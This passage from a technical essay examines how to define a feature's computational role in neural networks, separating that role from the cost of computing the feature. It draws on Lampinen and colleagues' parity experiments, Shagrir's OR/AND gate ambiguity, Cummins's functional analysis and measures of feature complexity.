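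Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in transformers that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained these on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions of the models matched the originals less well in the unfamiliar languages, but not on more deeply nested Java. The largest effect came from simplifying one component that seemed to help copy names from earlier in the code. On repeated names, agreement with the original was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages. All these networks were small, and they simplified only one component at a time.

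Later work found related problems with circuits, the subnetworks that researchers extract to explain a particular behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that choosing different but equivalent examples of a concept can produce a substantially different circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that circuits identified by hand, and most of those found automatically, often reproduced a language model's correct answers but not its mistakes. Such a circuit describes the task better than it describes the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) studied pairs of equally large circuits in which the one with the better score on a standard measure reproduces the model's behaviour less well on held-out inputs. Searching harder for a high-scoring circuit would not solve that problem.

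### Swapping 0 and 1

More test inputs can show whether the description should name "circle" or "red", but they can't remove another ambiguity that philosophers of computation have identified. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, illustrates it with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output, each at a high or low voltage. The output is high when at least one input is high. This makes it an OR gate only if high voltage stands for 1.

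| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is OR and the fourth is AND. The swap has to apply to both inputs and outputs, because swapping only the output would give yet another function. In the 2024 experiments on strings of bits, a complete swap leaves "copy bit A" unchanged. It turns "the sum of the four parity bits is odd" into "the sum is even", because flipping four bits doesn't change whether their sum is odd, so only the flipped output has an effect.

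Egan rejects deviant interpretations because they explain nothing about the capacity in question, and one could dismiss the AND reading for the same reason. Shagrir replies with the example of a gate that controls a robotic arm, which has a pressure sensor on each side of its grip. In one arrangement, high voltage stands for pressure, and the output is high if there is pressure on either side. In the other, low voltage stands for pressure, and the output is low only if there is pressure on both sides. The gate is physically the same in both arrangements, but OR explains the arm's movement in the first and AND explains it in the second.

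Shagrir answers that the identity of the computation depends on what the voltages represent. This settles the robotic case but is awkward for Egan, who treats representational content as a gloss and the computation as real.

Other philosophers hold that the gate's use, meaning its immediate causes and effects, determines the reading. In this case, those involve the sensors and the arm. Shagrir objects that the ambiguity can return if we include the sensors and the arm in the system and relabel everything together, so some defenders add facts about the wider environment. Another proposal lets the reading depend on what the investigator wants to explain. This gives a definite answer for each investigation, but it makes the computation partly relative to the investigator.

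Computation can also be defined without 0 and 1. AND and OR would then be two names for one pattern of voltages, and we wouldn't need to choose between them. However, this definition can't account for why one name explains the arm's movement better than the other. It also leaves open how to group voltages into "high" and "low".

For a trained classifier, the training labels determine what its outputs mean, and the pictures determine what its inputs mean. If 1 means "accept", a network might accept anything that is red or a circle. We could also say that it rejects anything that is both blue and square. Both descriptions are correct because they give the same input-output table.

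The labels settle how to read the network's output only relative to the people who assigned them. The training procedure works with the numbers 0 and 1 and would run identically if the researchers had meant "reject" by 1. Somebody could also connect the finished network to a machine that discards the object when the output is 1, and then the original labels and the present use would support different readings. Lampinen and colleagues can go by the labels because they want to know whether a network learned the task they set. The labels help less with a hidden unit, which has no label of its own. If such a unit is active whenever a picture contains red or a circle, its activity signals "red or circle" and its inactivity signals "blue and square", and the training labels do not favour either description.

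## Defining a feature's role by its contribution to the output

Lampinen and colleagues define a feature's computational role as "the downstream contribution of a feature to the desired output behavior", and they consider that contribution only "once that feature's value has been computed". A feature table lets us work out this contribution for any single feature.

Their example is a network that labels sentences with two outputs. The first is 1 if the sentence contains the word "cake" and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the sentence is grammatical and 0 otherwise. Four short sentences cover all the combinations.

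| Sentence | Contains "cake" | Grammatical | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker iced the cake | 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |
| Cake the iced baker the | 1 | 0 | [1, 0] |
| The baker locked the shop | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| Shop the locked baker the | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |

A program can find "cake" by searching for one word. Judging grammar is much harder, because it depends on the order of all the words and how they fit together. In the last column, however, each feature sets one output and doesn't affect the other, so Lampinen and colleagues say that both have the role of direct output.

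Such comparisons need a definition of role that doesn't refer to the network's internal activity. The abstract of *A rose by any other representation*, a workshop talk on the same subject, suggests that systems might represent some features too strongly or too weakly relative to the features' roles. That claim would be circular if we measured a feature's role by how strongly the network represents it.

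### Where the cost ends and the role begins

The condition about the value having been computed splits the route from sentence to answer into two steps:

input → feature value → output

All the computation the network uses to get from the sentence to the value "grammatical" belongs to the first step. The feature's role is what that value does in the second step. Without the condition, the contribution of grammaticality would include the work of parsing the sentence, and two features could rarely have equal roles unless they were equally hard to compute.

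The word "once" needn't refer to a particular layer. The table pairs feature values with answers, and it would be correct even if the network never held a finished value anywhere. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues do tie the split to a layer. In the network that reports one bit and the parity of four others, they point out that the task remaining at the last hidden layer is the same for both features, which is to sort the activity into two classes with a linear rule. This claim is stronger than saying the features have equal roles in the table, because it also describes how much the network has computed by that layer.

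A feature has a role only relative to a particular list of features, because the same computation can belong to the features or to the rule G, depending on which features we name. If we name parity, its role is direct output, and computing it includes both adding the four bits and taking the remainder. If we name the sum instead, its role is to make the second output 1 for sums of 1 and 3 and 0 for other sums. If we name the four bits separately, each bit's role is to reverse the second output whenever that bit changes.

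Lampinen and colleagues accept that their line is a convention. They think one could also reasonably say that a feature's complexity changes its computational role, depending on where one separates Marr's level of the problem from his level of the procedure. They don't expect a different line to change their results. That seems right for the measurements, which would be the same under any terminology, but two features that differ in complexity can be described as having the same role only if complexity isn't part of the role.

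### An exchange test for equal roles

The rule G also gives an exact definition of a feature's role. With every feature except fⱼ fixed at a setting s, the answers G(v, s) for each value v of fⱼ form a list. The role of fⱼ is the collection of these lists, one for each s. The role of "cake" has two lists, one for grammatical sentences and one for ungrammatical ones. Adding the word changes the answer from [0, 1] to [1, 1] in the first case and from [0, 0] to [1, 0] in the second. A feature has no role if changing its value never changes the answer, like texture in a network that outputs only shape and colour.

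The lists for "cake" and for grammaticality are not identical, because they concern different outputs. We can still call the roles equal if the features are interchangeable, which we test by exchanging them in G and checking whether relabelling restores the original rule. For a rule with two features, this means finding a p and an r such that

G(p⁻¹(v₂), p(v₁)) = r(G(v₁, v₂)) for all values v₁ and v₂.

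Here p pairs each value of the first feature with one value of the second, p⁻¹ reverses the pairing, and r relabels the outputs. In the sentence example, p pairs yes with yes and no with no, and r swaps the two outputs. Any further features in the rule stay in their places, but we may rename their values too.

The rule "red and not a circle" needs a different pairing, because being red counts towards a yes and being a circle counts against it. If p pairs "red" with "not a circle", exchanging colour and shape leaves the rule unchanged, so they share a role. Because we can rename values, the two inputs of Shagrir's electronic gate also share a role, whether we read the gate as AND or as OR.

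The relabelling r needs a limit. Consider a network with two outputs, a and "exactly one of a and b is 1". Its four input settings give four different answers, so if r could shuffle whole answers freely, it could undo the exchange of a and b, and they would pass the test. They should fail, because changing a changes both outputs, while changing b changes only the second. We therefore let r only reorder the separate outputs and rename the values within each one, which makes a and b fail the test.

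### Roles in four small functions

Let a, b and c be independent bits, each equal to 1 half the time. The table shows when flipping one bit, with the others held fixed, changes the output of four simple functions. XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| Output | Flipping a matters | Flipping b matters | Flipping c matters | Equal roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [a, b] | always | always | (absent) | a and b |
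| a AND b | when b = 1 | when a = 1 | (absent) | a and b |
| a XOR b | always | always | (absent) | a and b |
| if a then b, else c | when b ≠ c | when a = 1 | when a = 0 | b and c |

In each of the first three functions, a and b share a role, but that role differs between functions. With separate outputs, a alone determines the first output. With AND, changing a changes the output only when b is 1. With XOR, changing a always changes the output, but b determines whether changing a from 0 to 1 turns the output on or off.

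The last function is a selector. Suppose a network answers one of two questions about a picture, and an instruction, a, determines which one. When a is 1, the network outputs b, which is whether the object is red. When a is 0, it outputs c, which is whether the object is a circle. Flipping a changes the output whenever b and c differ, which is half the time. Flipping b or c alone also changes it half the time. An experimenter who measured only how often the output changed would conclude that all three features had the same role, although a selects whether the network outputs b or c.

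The exchange test separates a from b and c in the function "if a then b, else c". Exchanging b and c gives "if a then c, else b", and renaming the values of a restores the original function. Exchanging a and b gives "if b then a, else c", and no renaming of values can restore the original. This is because flipping b changes the output only when a is true, whereas flipping a changes it only when b and c differ, and renaming values can't turn a condition on one feature into a condition on two.

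A second possible measure is the share of cases in which a feature's value equals the output. For the selector, b and c each match the output 75% of the time, while a matches it 50% of the time, which is chance. This measure distinguishes a from b, but only by giving a the same score as an irrelevant feature. Both features of XOR get the same misleading score. Even together, the two measures can't distinguish b's role in the selector from its role in "a AND b". In both functions, flipping b changes the output half the time, and b matches the output 75% of the time. However, when a is 0, AND always outputs 0, while the selector outputs c.

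Average effects also depend on how often each input occurs. If a is 1 in 90% of cases, flipping b changes the selector's output 90% of the time and flipping c only 10% of the time. The function hasn't changed, and b and c still pass the exchange test.

A selector's effect also has no fixed direction. Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output if b is 1 and c is 0, and lowers it if b is 0 and c is 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes something similar in language models, using "feature" for an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary. Some entries seem to help copy or look up a word from the prompt. Copying "apple" involves different output scores from copying "car", so an entry can help with both without pushing the scores in the same direction. For one type of autoencoder, the analysis placed none of 135 such entries in its categories for effects along a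 single line. But it classed 105 as undefined and 29 as unresolved, so the count is weak evidence on its own.

Features with equal roles may also affect the output by different routes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses a circuit with four input bits and three gates, each of which returns 1 if its two inputs are equal. The first gate compares bits one and two, the second compares bits three and four, and the third compares the two results. The final output is 1 exactly when the sum of the four bits is even, so swapping any two bits doesn't affect it. The first and third bits therefore have the same role in G, but they have different positions in the circuit. If we hold the second gate's result at 1, flipping the first bit still changes the output, but flipping the third no longer does.

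### The desired task and the trained network

The word "desired" in the 2024 definition refers to what the researchers want the network to do. We can call a feature's contribution to that behaviour its task role. Its trained role is its contribution to the answers the network actually gives. We find the trained role by replacing the desired table with one that describes the network's behaviour. If the network gives the desired answer for every input in D, the two tables are identical and so are the roles. The accuracy threshold in the 2024 experiments keeps the tables similar, but they can still differ for several reasons.

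The simplest reason a feature's role in a trained network can differ from its role in the task is incomplete learning. In the bracket transformers' task, all five properties had the role of direct output. After training, their roles were less equal because the networks learned some properties better than others, and an output that is often wrong doesn't reliably follow its feature.

When a feature is rare, a network can have high overall accuracy even if the feature's presence often fails to change its answer. Suppose a network must report a feature that has the value 1 in 10% of inputs. It would be 90% accurate if it always answered 0, and 95% accurate if it recognised half of the positive cases and made no other errors. In the second case, the feature's presence fails to change the answer half the time. Lampinen and colleagues included features this rare in one experiment, but the networks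 got all of them right, so the problem did not arise.

Redundant features can also make a feature's role in the trained network differ from its role in the task, but in another way. Suppose a researcher wants a network to recognise circles but trains it only on red circles and blue squares. Shape has the task role of direct output, but colour may have that role in the trained network. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in most earlier research on shortcuts (easy cues that networks learn in place of the intended ones), features competed like this to predict one label. They avoided the competition by giving each feature its own output.

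One of their experiments did let two features compete. They took networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature and trained new classifiers on the networks' internal activity. The new label matched each feature with the same probability, so the two features had equal roles in the task. The researchers then measured reliance on each feature much as Hermann and Lampinen had done. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became stronger predictors, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one, even though the features' roles in the task remained equal.

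The trained role can also depend on the inputs. The abstract of *A rose by any other representation* raises the possibility that a system's computations shift when the data distribution changes. For example, a network might output the correct shape when the background is plain but respond to colour instead when it is cluttered. As with the table, a claim about a trained role has to specify D.

Decoding doesn't reveal either role. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Even that prediction is only indirect evidence that the signals contributed to people's categorisations.

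### What to match before calling two roles equal

Two features can differ in ways unrelated to how hard they are to compute. Some of these differences change a feature's role, so two features must match in these respects to have equal roles. Other differences, such as how often a feature occurs, affect only how the network learns. Researchers also need to match features in these respects if they want to attribute a difference in the network's activity to how hard the features are to compute, because otherwise frequency, for example, could explain it just as well.

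| What to match | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Number of possible answers | Role |
| Weight in the training loss | Training history, unless the weight is zero |
| Frequency | Training history |
| Output position | Training history |
| Statistical independence | Partly role, partly training history |

A feature with ten values can't be exchanged with a feature that has two, because their values can't be paired one to one. This mismatch occurred when Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on English sentences generated from a small grammar. Some outputs identified a noun, and others reported only whether a noun was singular or plural. Under the verbal definition, both features have the role of direct output, but they fail the exchange test. Near the output, the identity of a noun accounted for much more of the network's activity than whether it was plural. A later experiment used pictures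 of three objects to compare properties of one object with same-or-different relations between the other two. The researchers divided the colours, shapes and textures into two arbitrary groups each, so that every output had two possible values.

The weight in the training loss determines how much an error on one output counts relative to an error on another. Doubling it may speed up learning of that output, but doesn't change G. If the weight is zero, however, the answer is no longer part of what the researchers are training the network to give. Lampinen and colleagues trained some transformers in stages, phasing in the loss for one feature at a time over 100 passes through the data, so the desired task in effect gained a feature at each stage. The activity linked to a feature tended to increase even before its loss had any weight, which the researchers attribute to the transformer using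 the same processing for every answer. At that point the feature had a growing representation but did not yet have a role in the task being trained.

A feature's frequency also doesn't affect G. In the experiment with rare features, the researchers trained networks on two single-bit features and two parity features. One feature of each kind equaled 1 in half of the examples, and the other equaled 1 in a tenth of them. All four had the role of direct output, with two possible answers, but the rare features accounted for less of the activity than common features of the same difficulty.

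In transformers that give their answers one after another, features that came earlier in the output sequence generally had stronger representations just before the output. The exchange test allows us to reorder the outputs, so position is not part of a feature's role. If we ruled out reordering, no two features with separate outputs could share a role, and the example of "cake" and grammaticality would fail. I count position as training history because it is part of the format in which the network learned to answer. To deal with its effect, the experiments used a new random order for each training run.

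Statistical independence between features matters for two reasons. First, if some combinations of values never occur, several versions of G fit the data and the roles are undetermined, as with the red circles and blue squares. Second, even if every combination occurs and the roles are well defined, a correlation lets one feature partly predict another's label, which can influence how the network learns that other feature. For strings of letters, Lampinen and colleagues first assigned each feature's label independently and then redrew the relevant letters until they produced that label. The features of the bracket strings were not fully independent. For instance, longer strings tend to have more outermost pairs of brackets, so the researchers controlled for length in their analysis.

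### Function as contribution to a capacity

Philosophers of science have a similar idea about the parts of organisms and machines. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) held that a part's function is whatever it does that helps explain how the whole system is able to do something. The heart pumps and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports oxygen and waste, so pumping is the heart's function relative to that explanation. Similarly, a worker's function on an assembly line is whatever ability helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, an ability that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function with respect to another.

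A feature's computational role is also a contribution to something the whole system does, and it too is relative to an analysis, in this case the choice of features. The parallel isn't exact, because Cummins was writing about parts and activities that have abilities of their own, whereas a feature is a property of the input. The nearest equivalent to one of his parts would be whatever part of the network carries the feature's value.

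Cummins also held that an analysis explains more if the abilities it appeals to are simpler than the one it explains and different in kind, and if their organisation is complex. By this standard, the cake and grammaticality table explains very little, because G just copies the values to the outputs, and almost all of the network's ability to judge grammar remains inside the feature. This is an advantage for an experiment on equal roles, because it is hard to dispute that two copied values contribute in the same way.

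The two definitions differ in whether they depend on intentions. Cummins set aside what designers or users want, noting that someone may intend a device to prevent accidents even if it can't. He included complex computers among the systems whose real and intended functions may differ. His account therefore fits the trained role better than the task role. The task role is closer to what Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, calls the etiological approach, which defines a thing's function by its history, usually of design or natural selection.

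An old objection to Cummins is that if having a function requires being able to perform it, a failing heart that can't pump efficiently doesn't have that function, so it can't be malfunctioning. Conley replies that an ability always depends on conditions. A heart that can't pump efficiently in ordinary conditions may be able to do so with medication. The whole circulation then depends on medication too, so the heart's ability still helps explain what the system can do. Similarly, if a network judges grammar correctly in short sentences but not in long ones, grammaticality has its desired role only when D is limited to short sentences.

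## Features that differ in cost but share a role

Two features can contribute to the output in the same way even if one has a much higher computation cost, meaning that its value is much harder to obtain from the raw input. In the network that outputs bit A and the parity of W, X, Y and Z, parity has the higher computation cost by every measure below, but how much higher depends heavily on the measure.

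### Measures of cost

Lampinen and colleagues mention three overlapping measures by which parity is harder than copying a bit. Parity needs a deeper and wider network, more training updates, and more examples before the network generalises. The size of the smallest network that can compute a function depends only on that function, but the number of updates and examples needed also depends on the learner, including its architecture and optimiser.

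Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used a fourth measure, usable information. Ordinary measures of information ignore how hard the information is to extract. If we encrypt a picture, the result still contains everything about the object's shape, because anyone with the key can reverse the encryption. But a simple decoder without the key can no longer recover the shape. Usable information counts only what a limited class of decoders can recover, and Fel and colleagues chose linear decoders, which they applied at each layer of a network. If we scale a feature's values to have a variance of 1, its usable information at a layer is R², the share of that variance that the decoder predicts. Their complexity score subtracts the average over n layers from 1:

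K = 1 − (R²₁ + … + R²ₙ) / n

A feature that a decoder can recover perfectly at every layer has K = 0. If R² is 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8 across the four layers of a network, then K = 0.75. A high K means the feature becomes easy to decode only late in the network, if at all.

A linear decoder applied to the raw bit strings recovers A perfectly but cannot recover parity at all. Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear decoder could also recover A from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, with at least 98% accuracy.

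How much computation a feature takes is different from how complicated the input looks. The amount of green in a crowded photograph takes little computation, while a plain string of bits can have a feature that takes a lot. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) measured how complicated inputs look by scoring the five images that most strongly activated each neuron in several vision transformers. The scores rose with depth in every model except DINOv2, where they peaked in the middle layers.

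### Why parity is hard to learn

Suppose we know W, X and Y but not Z. Whatever the sum of the three known bits, one value of Z makes the total even and the other makes it odd. Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the total is equally likely to be even or odd. The same argument works whichever bit is missing, so knowing one, two or three of the four bits gives no information about the parity.

Parity is unusual among functions of four bits because a learner that has found three of the four bits still does no better than chance. With AND, for example, a single 0 determines the output, so finding just one relevant bit already helps a learner do better than before.

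The training data give no hint either if we look at the bits one at a time. Each of the four bits matches the parity label in about half the strings, and so does every irrelevant bit. In a sample of 4,096 strings, chance typically moves this share by about 0.8 percentage points for relevant and irrelevant bits alike. A, on the other hand, matches its own label every time, so a learner can find it by checking 32 candidates. For parity, the learner has to find the right set of four bits, and the number of sets is

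(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960.

Only one of these sets has a parity that always matches the label, while the parity of any other set matches it half the time. If the strings have 64 bits, as the appendix of the 2024 paper states, there are 635,376 sets of four bits. This count understates the search, because a network's search isn't limited in advance to parities or to sets of four bits.

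Gradient descent adjusts the weights gradually instead of testing the sets one by one. According to earlier research summarised in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), the number of training steps needed to learn a parity grows roughly as the number of bits raised to a power that increases with the number of relevant bits. Accuracy then improves suddenly, after the weights have been changing in the right direction for some time without visibly affecting the loss. In the 2024 experiments, where parity took far longer to learn than A, Lampinen and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 passes through the training strings, with one update per pass.

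### A small network for both features

A network can copy A without hidden units by subtracting 0.5 from A and outputting 1 if the result is positive. But a single weighted sum with a threshold can't compute parity. Suppose it could, with a sum above the threshold meaning "odd". When X, Y and Z are all 0, changing W from 0 to 1 makes the total odd, so W must have a positive weight. When X is 1 and the other two are 0, the same change makes the total even, so W must have a negative weight, which contradicts the first case.

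One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem. Let s = W + X + Y + Z, and let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then the following expression gives the parity:

p = s − 2relu(s − 1) + 2relu(s − 2) − 2relu(s − 3)

| s | −2relu(s − 1) | +2relu(s − 2) | −2relu(s − 3) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
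| 4 | −6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

As s increases, p rises from 0 to 1, and then each relu term reverses the slope, so p zigzags between 1 and 0. Because s is never negative, relu(s) equals s, and four hidden units can supply all four terms. The units in the 2024 networks multiplied negative sums by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, so each computes 0.99relu(x) + 0.01x. Four units still suffice with slightly different weights, because we can cancel the added 0.01x terms by adjusting the weight on s and the constant.

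A further hidden layer can then hold p in one unit and A in another. The output layer treats them in the same way:

- first output = 1 if A > 0.5, otherwise 0
- second output = 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0

This last step stays the same if we exchange A and p and also exchange the two outputs, so the features pass the exchange test for equal roles. They differ only in the resources the earlier layers use to provide them. Carrying A forward took one unit per layer, while computing p took a sum, four hidden units and their weights.

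This network was built by hand, and training may produce a different one. Lampinen and colleagues consider it natural to compute the feature by summing the four bits first, but a network could also find the parity of W and X and the parity of Y and Z, then combine the two results. The final thresholds could be the same in both networks. The hand-built network also doesn't show how strongly a trained network represents each feature.

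### Where the measures disagree

A feature can be very hard to find even when a small network can compute it. Suppose parity depended on 16 of the 32 bits instead of four. Continuing the zigzag would take 16 hidden units, four times as many as before. But there are 601,080,390 possible sets of 16 bits, almost 17,000 times the number of sets of four.

Which network is smallest can depend on whether we count units or layers. Folding the sum s of the same 16 bits at 8, with s − 2relu(s − 8), gives a number between 0 and 8 that has the same parity as s. Three more folds, at 4, 2 and 1, reduce this number to 0 or 1. Each fold takes a layer of two units, so the network has eight hidden units in four layers. It has half as many hidden units as the zigzag network but four times as many hidden layers.

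One feature can also require far more computation than another but only a few more examples. A learner that knows the answer is the parity of four bits can check every set of four. On average, each random example eliminates half of the remaining wrong sets. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong set survives is about 0.1%. A learner that knows the answer is a single bit reaches the same confidence after 15. Parity therefore needs only ten more examples, although the learner has over 1,100 times as many candidates to check. The 4,096 training strings in the 2024 experiments contained far more information than such a learner would need, so a shortage of information did not cause the slow learning.

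Real networks can't trade examples for computation so simply. Paren trained small transformers, and plain layered networks like the one for bit strings, on parities that depend on half of the bits. The table gives the transformer's percent accuracy on an 18-bit feature. One set of runs had 10,000 training steps, and the other had 1.25 steps per training example.

| Training examples | Training, 10,000 steps | Test, 10,000 steps | Training, scaled steps | Test, scaled steps |
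|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |

With 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the smallest training set and generalised best from 8,000 examples. Given 80,000 examples, it couldn't fit the training strings in 10,000 steps, but it reached perfect accuracy in 100,000. The number of examples needed to learn the feature therefore depends on the number of steps. The two step budgets are the same for 8,000 examples, so the differences in that row presumably reflect variation between runs.

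More steps did not always make up for more varied data. On a 22-bit feature, the transformer reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples, but only 77.1% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. In the plain networks, by contrast, the largest feature they could reliably learn within 10,000 steps grew from 16 bits with 8,000 examples to 22 bits with 80,000. Architecture alone may not explain the difference, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters, and the learning rates and regularisation (measures against overfitting) differed too.

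Usable information has a different weakness because K depends on which layers we average over. In the hand-built network, R² for parity is 0 at the input and 1 at the first hidden layer, so averaging over the two gives K = 0.5. Adding eight layers that only pass the value along would lower K to 0.1, even though the function and the work of computing it would stay the same.

Paren also lists definitions of simplicity based on low frequency, the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, and the length of the shortest program, and notes that researchers have not agreed on one. He expects the measures to correlate strongly except on carefully constructed functions. Parity is one such function, so it is useful for showing how the measures disagree, but it is not simpler than copying A under any of them.

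### Matched roles in the 2024 tasks

Lampinen and colleagues varied cost in six kinds of task, and each feature always had its own answer. The table summarises the designs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain layered network, and a ResNet is a convolutional network with connections that skip layers.

| Task | Networks | Training examples | Held-out accuracy | Remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
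| Strings of bits | MLP | 4,096 | 100% | Very few |
| Letter sequences | Transformer | 16,384 | Above 99% in runs with dropout | Position in the output |
| Bracket strings | Transformer | 131,072 | Imperfect, varied by feature | Position, number of answers, correlations, errors |
| English sentences | Transformer | 32,768 | Above 95% | Position, number of answers |
| Colour, texture and shape | CNN and ResNet | 8,192 | Above 95% | Very few |
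| Same-or-different relations | CNN and ResNet | 32,768 | Above 95% | Features belong to different objects |

The two features match most closely in the strings of bits, because each has two equally common values and they are independent of each other. Further experiments replaced parity with other nonlinear features, starting with a simple AND of several bits, to see how the results changed with the difficulty of the feature.

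The letter sequences used nine letters, A to I, and had eight features. Each feature had its own block of five letters, so an input was 40 letters long. Four features required an exact match with a target of one to four letters. Three required all but one letter of a target to match, for targets of two to four letters. The last was 1 if an odd number of letters matched a four-letter target. If the target were ABCD, the letters ABCE would give 0 for the exact match but 1 for the other two kinds of feature.

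All eight features had two equally common answers, so their roles were well matched, although their positions in the output differed. The reported accuracy was above 99% in a version with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

The odd-count feature resembles the parity of four bits, but it is probably easier to learn. A random letter matches its target only one time in nine, so single letters carry information about the count. If the letters are equally likely before the researchers balance the labels, one matching letter raises the probability of an odd count from 50% to about 86%, whereas with fair bits it would stay at 50%. Paren cites a similar theoretical result that networks trained by gradient descent can learn parities under some uneven input distributions that remove the usual obstacle. The same formula can therefore be easier to learn on some data than on other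 data.

The bracket strings had at most 64 symbols and used the same bracket types and ten-level limit as those of Friedman and colleagues. In the string ([]{<>}[])(), for example, the first bracket is round, the first bracket at the greatest depth is angled, the greatest depth is three, and there are two outermost pairs. The fifth feature, which is three here, is the greatest number of pairs directly inside any single pair, or the number of outermost pairs if that is larger. A network can find the first bracket's type without working out the nesting, but the other four features depend on the nesting.

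The features' roles match least well in this task. A depth can have up to ten values, and another feature may have a different number of possible answers. Because of this and the correlations and errors mentioned earlier, a difference between features could have several causes besides cost.

The English sentences came from a grammar with two structures, in which the links between nouns and verbs are either nested or follow one another. In a nested sentence such as "The boys that the teacher likes laugh", a network has to match "boys" with "laugh" before it can identify the main noun. The transformers also output the tense, the structure of the sentence, whether each noun was plural, and whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative. These answers differ greatly in how much computation they require, and the networks learned them well. But tense has two possible values, emotional tone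 has three, and a noun's identity has more, so not all the roles match.

The pictures of single objects avoid this problem, because colour, texture and shape each have ten values and vary independently. Colour is the easiest of the three to compute, since a network can read it from any one pixel of the object, whereas shape requires information from a larger area. Both the CNNs and the ResNets learned colour fastest and shape slowest. The objects varied in position but not in rotation, so shape may have been easier to compute than in Hermann and Lampinen's earlier pictures.

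In the pictures of three objects, the relational feature "same colour" resembles parity in that seeing only one of the two objects doesn't help you predict the answer, provided matching and non-matching pairs are equally common for each colour. Every output had two possible values, but the position of the relevant objects still differed, since the relational features always concerned the two objects on the right of the picture and the basic features concerned the single object on the left.

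### Unequal roles in an ImageNet network

At about the same time, Fel and colleagues published a study of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. They use "feature" to mean a direction in the network's activity, not a property of the input. They learned a dictionary of 10,000 such directions, ten for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, from the layer before the output. When they rebuilt the activity from this dictionary, over 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same.

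They then calculated K for every dictionary entry and examined groups of similar entries. The simple entries responded to things like grass, sky, lines and watermarks, while some of the most complex responded to whiskers and insect legs. Entries with higher K also tended to become decodable later in training (a correlation of nearly 0.5). Squaring that correlation shows that K accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in when entries became decodable, so even two closely related measures of cost can rank many entries differently.

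The score for a category is a weighted sum of the entries' values, y = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, so entry i contributes wᵢzᵢ. The importance of an entry is the average size of its contribution, ignoring sign. After one pass through the training data, importance and complexity had no clear relation. After 90 passes, simpler entries were generally more important.

The features in this result have unequal roles, because the entries feed into the same category scores with different weights, and a difference in importance is a difference in role. The result suggests that training gave features that are easy to compute larger roles in the network's decisions. It doesn't show what happens when an easy-to-compute feature and a hard-to-compute one have the same role, which is the case the 2024 tasks by Lampinen and colleagues isolate.

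How often an entry appears also affects its importance score. An entry that contributes 1 in half of the pictures has an average importance of 0.5. One that contributes 10 but appears in only 1% of pictures has an average importance of 0.1, although it may determine the network's answer whenever it appears. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also found that removing the most complex entries step by step noticeably reduced the network's accuracy, so entries that score low individually can still matter a great deal together.

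The average complexity of the top 1% of entries by importance fell during training, while the average over all entries rose and then levelled off. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. But K measures true complexity only if each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear decoder to read, which they acknowledge is clearly false early in training. Some of the apparent simplification could therefore come from features becoming easier to read at each layer rather than from a shorter computation.

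Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation for why a cheap feature often gets the larger role. They measure the cost of a rule by the number of bits needed to describe it. For N training examples, the total cost is

bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label,

where the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the true probabilities would. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 extra bits per label, while a complex one takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The complex rule costs 1,000 bits more to describe but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it has the lower total only when there are more than 2,500 examples.

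A test of this account used pictures of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. Besides the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark also helped to predict the answer. A larger set of possible watermarks made that feature harder to learn. With more training data, the networks shifted from relying on easier features to relying on harder ones that predicted the label better, in the order the theory predicted. In this setting, a feature's role in the trained network can depend on how hard it is to learn, because another feature can partly take its place.

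When parity has its own output, no other feature can take its place. The value of A doesn't help the network predict the parity label, so the simpler feature can't fill that role. By the same accounting, a network that guesses the parity uses one extra bit per string. Specifying one of the 35,960 sets of four bits takes about 15.1 bits, so for an ideal learner with parity built in, the correct rule saves more bits than it takes to specify after 16 strings. A real network doesn't start with parity built in and takes far longer to learn the rule.

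## Measuring a feature's role inside a trained network

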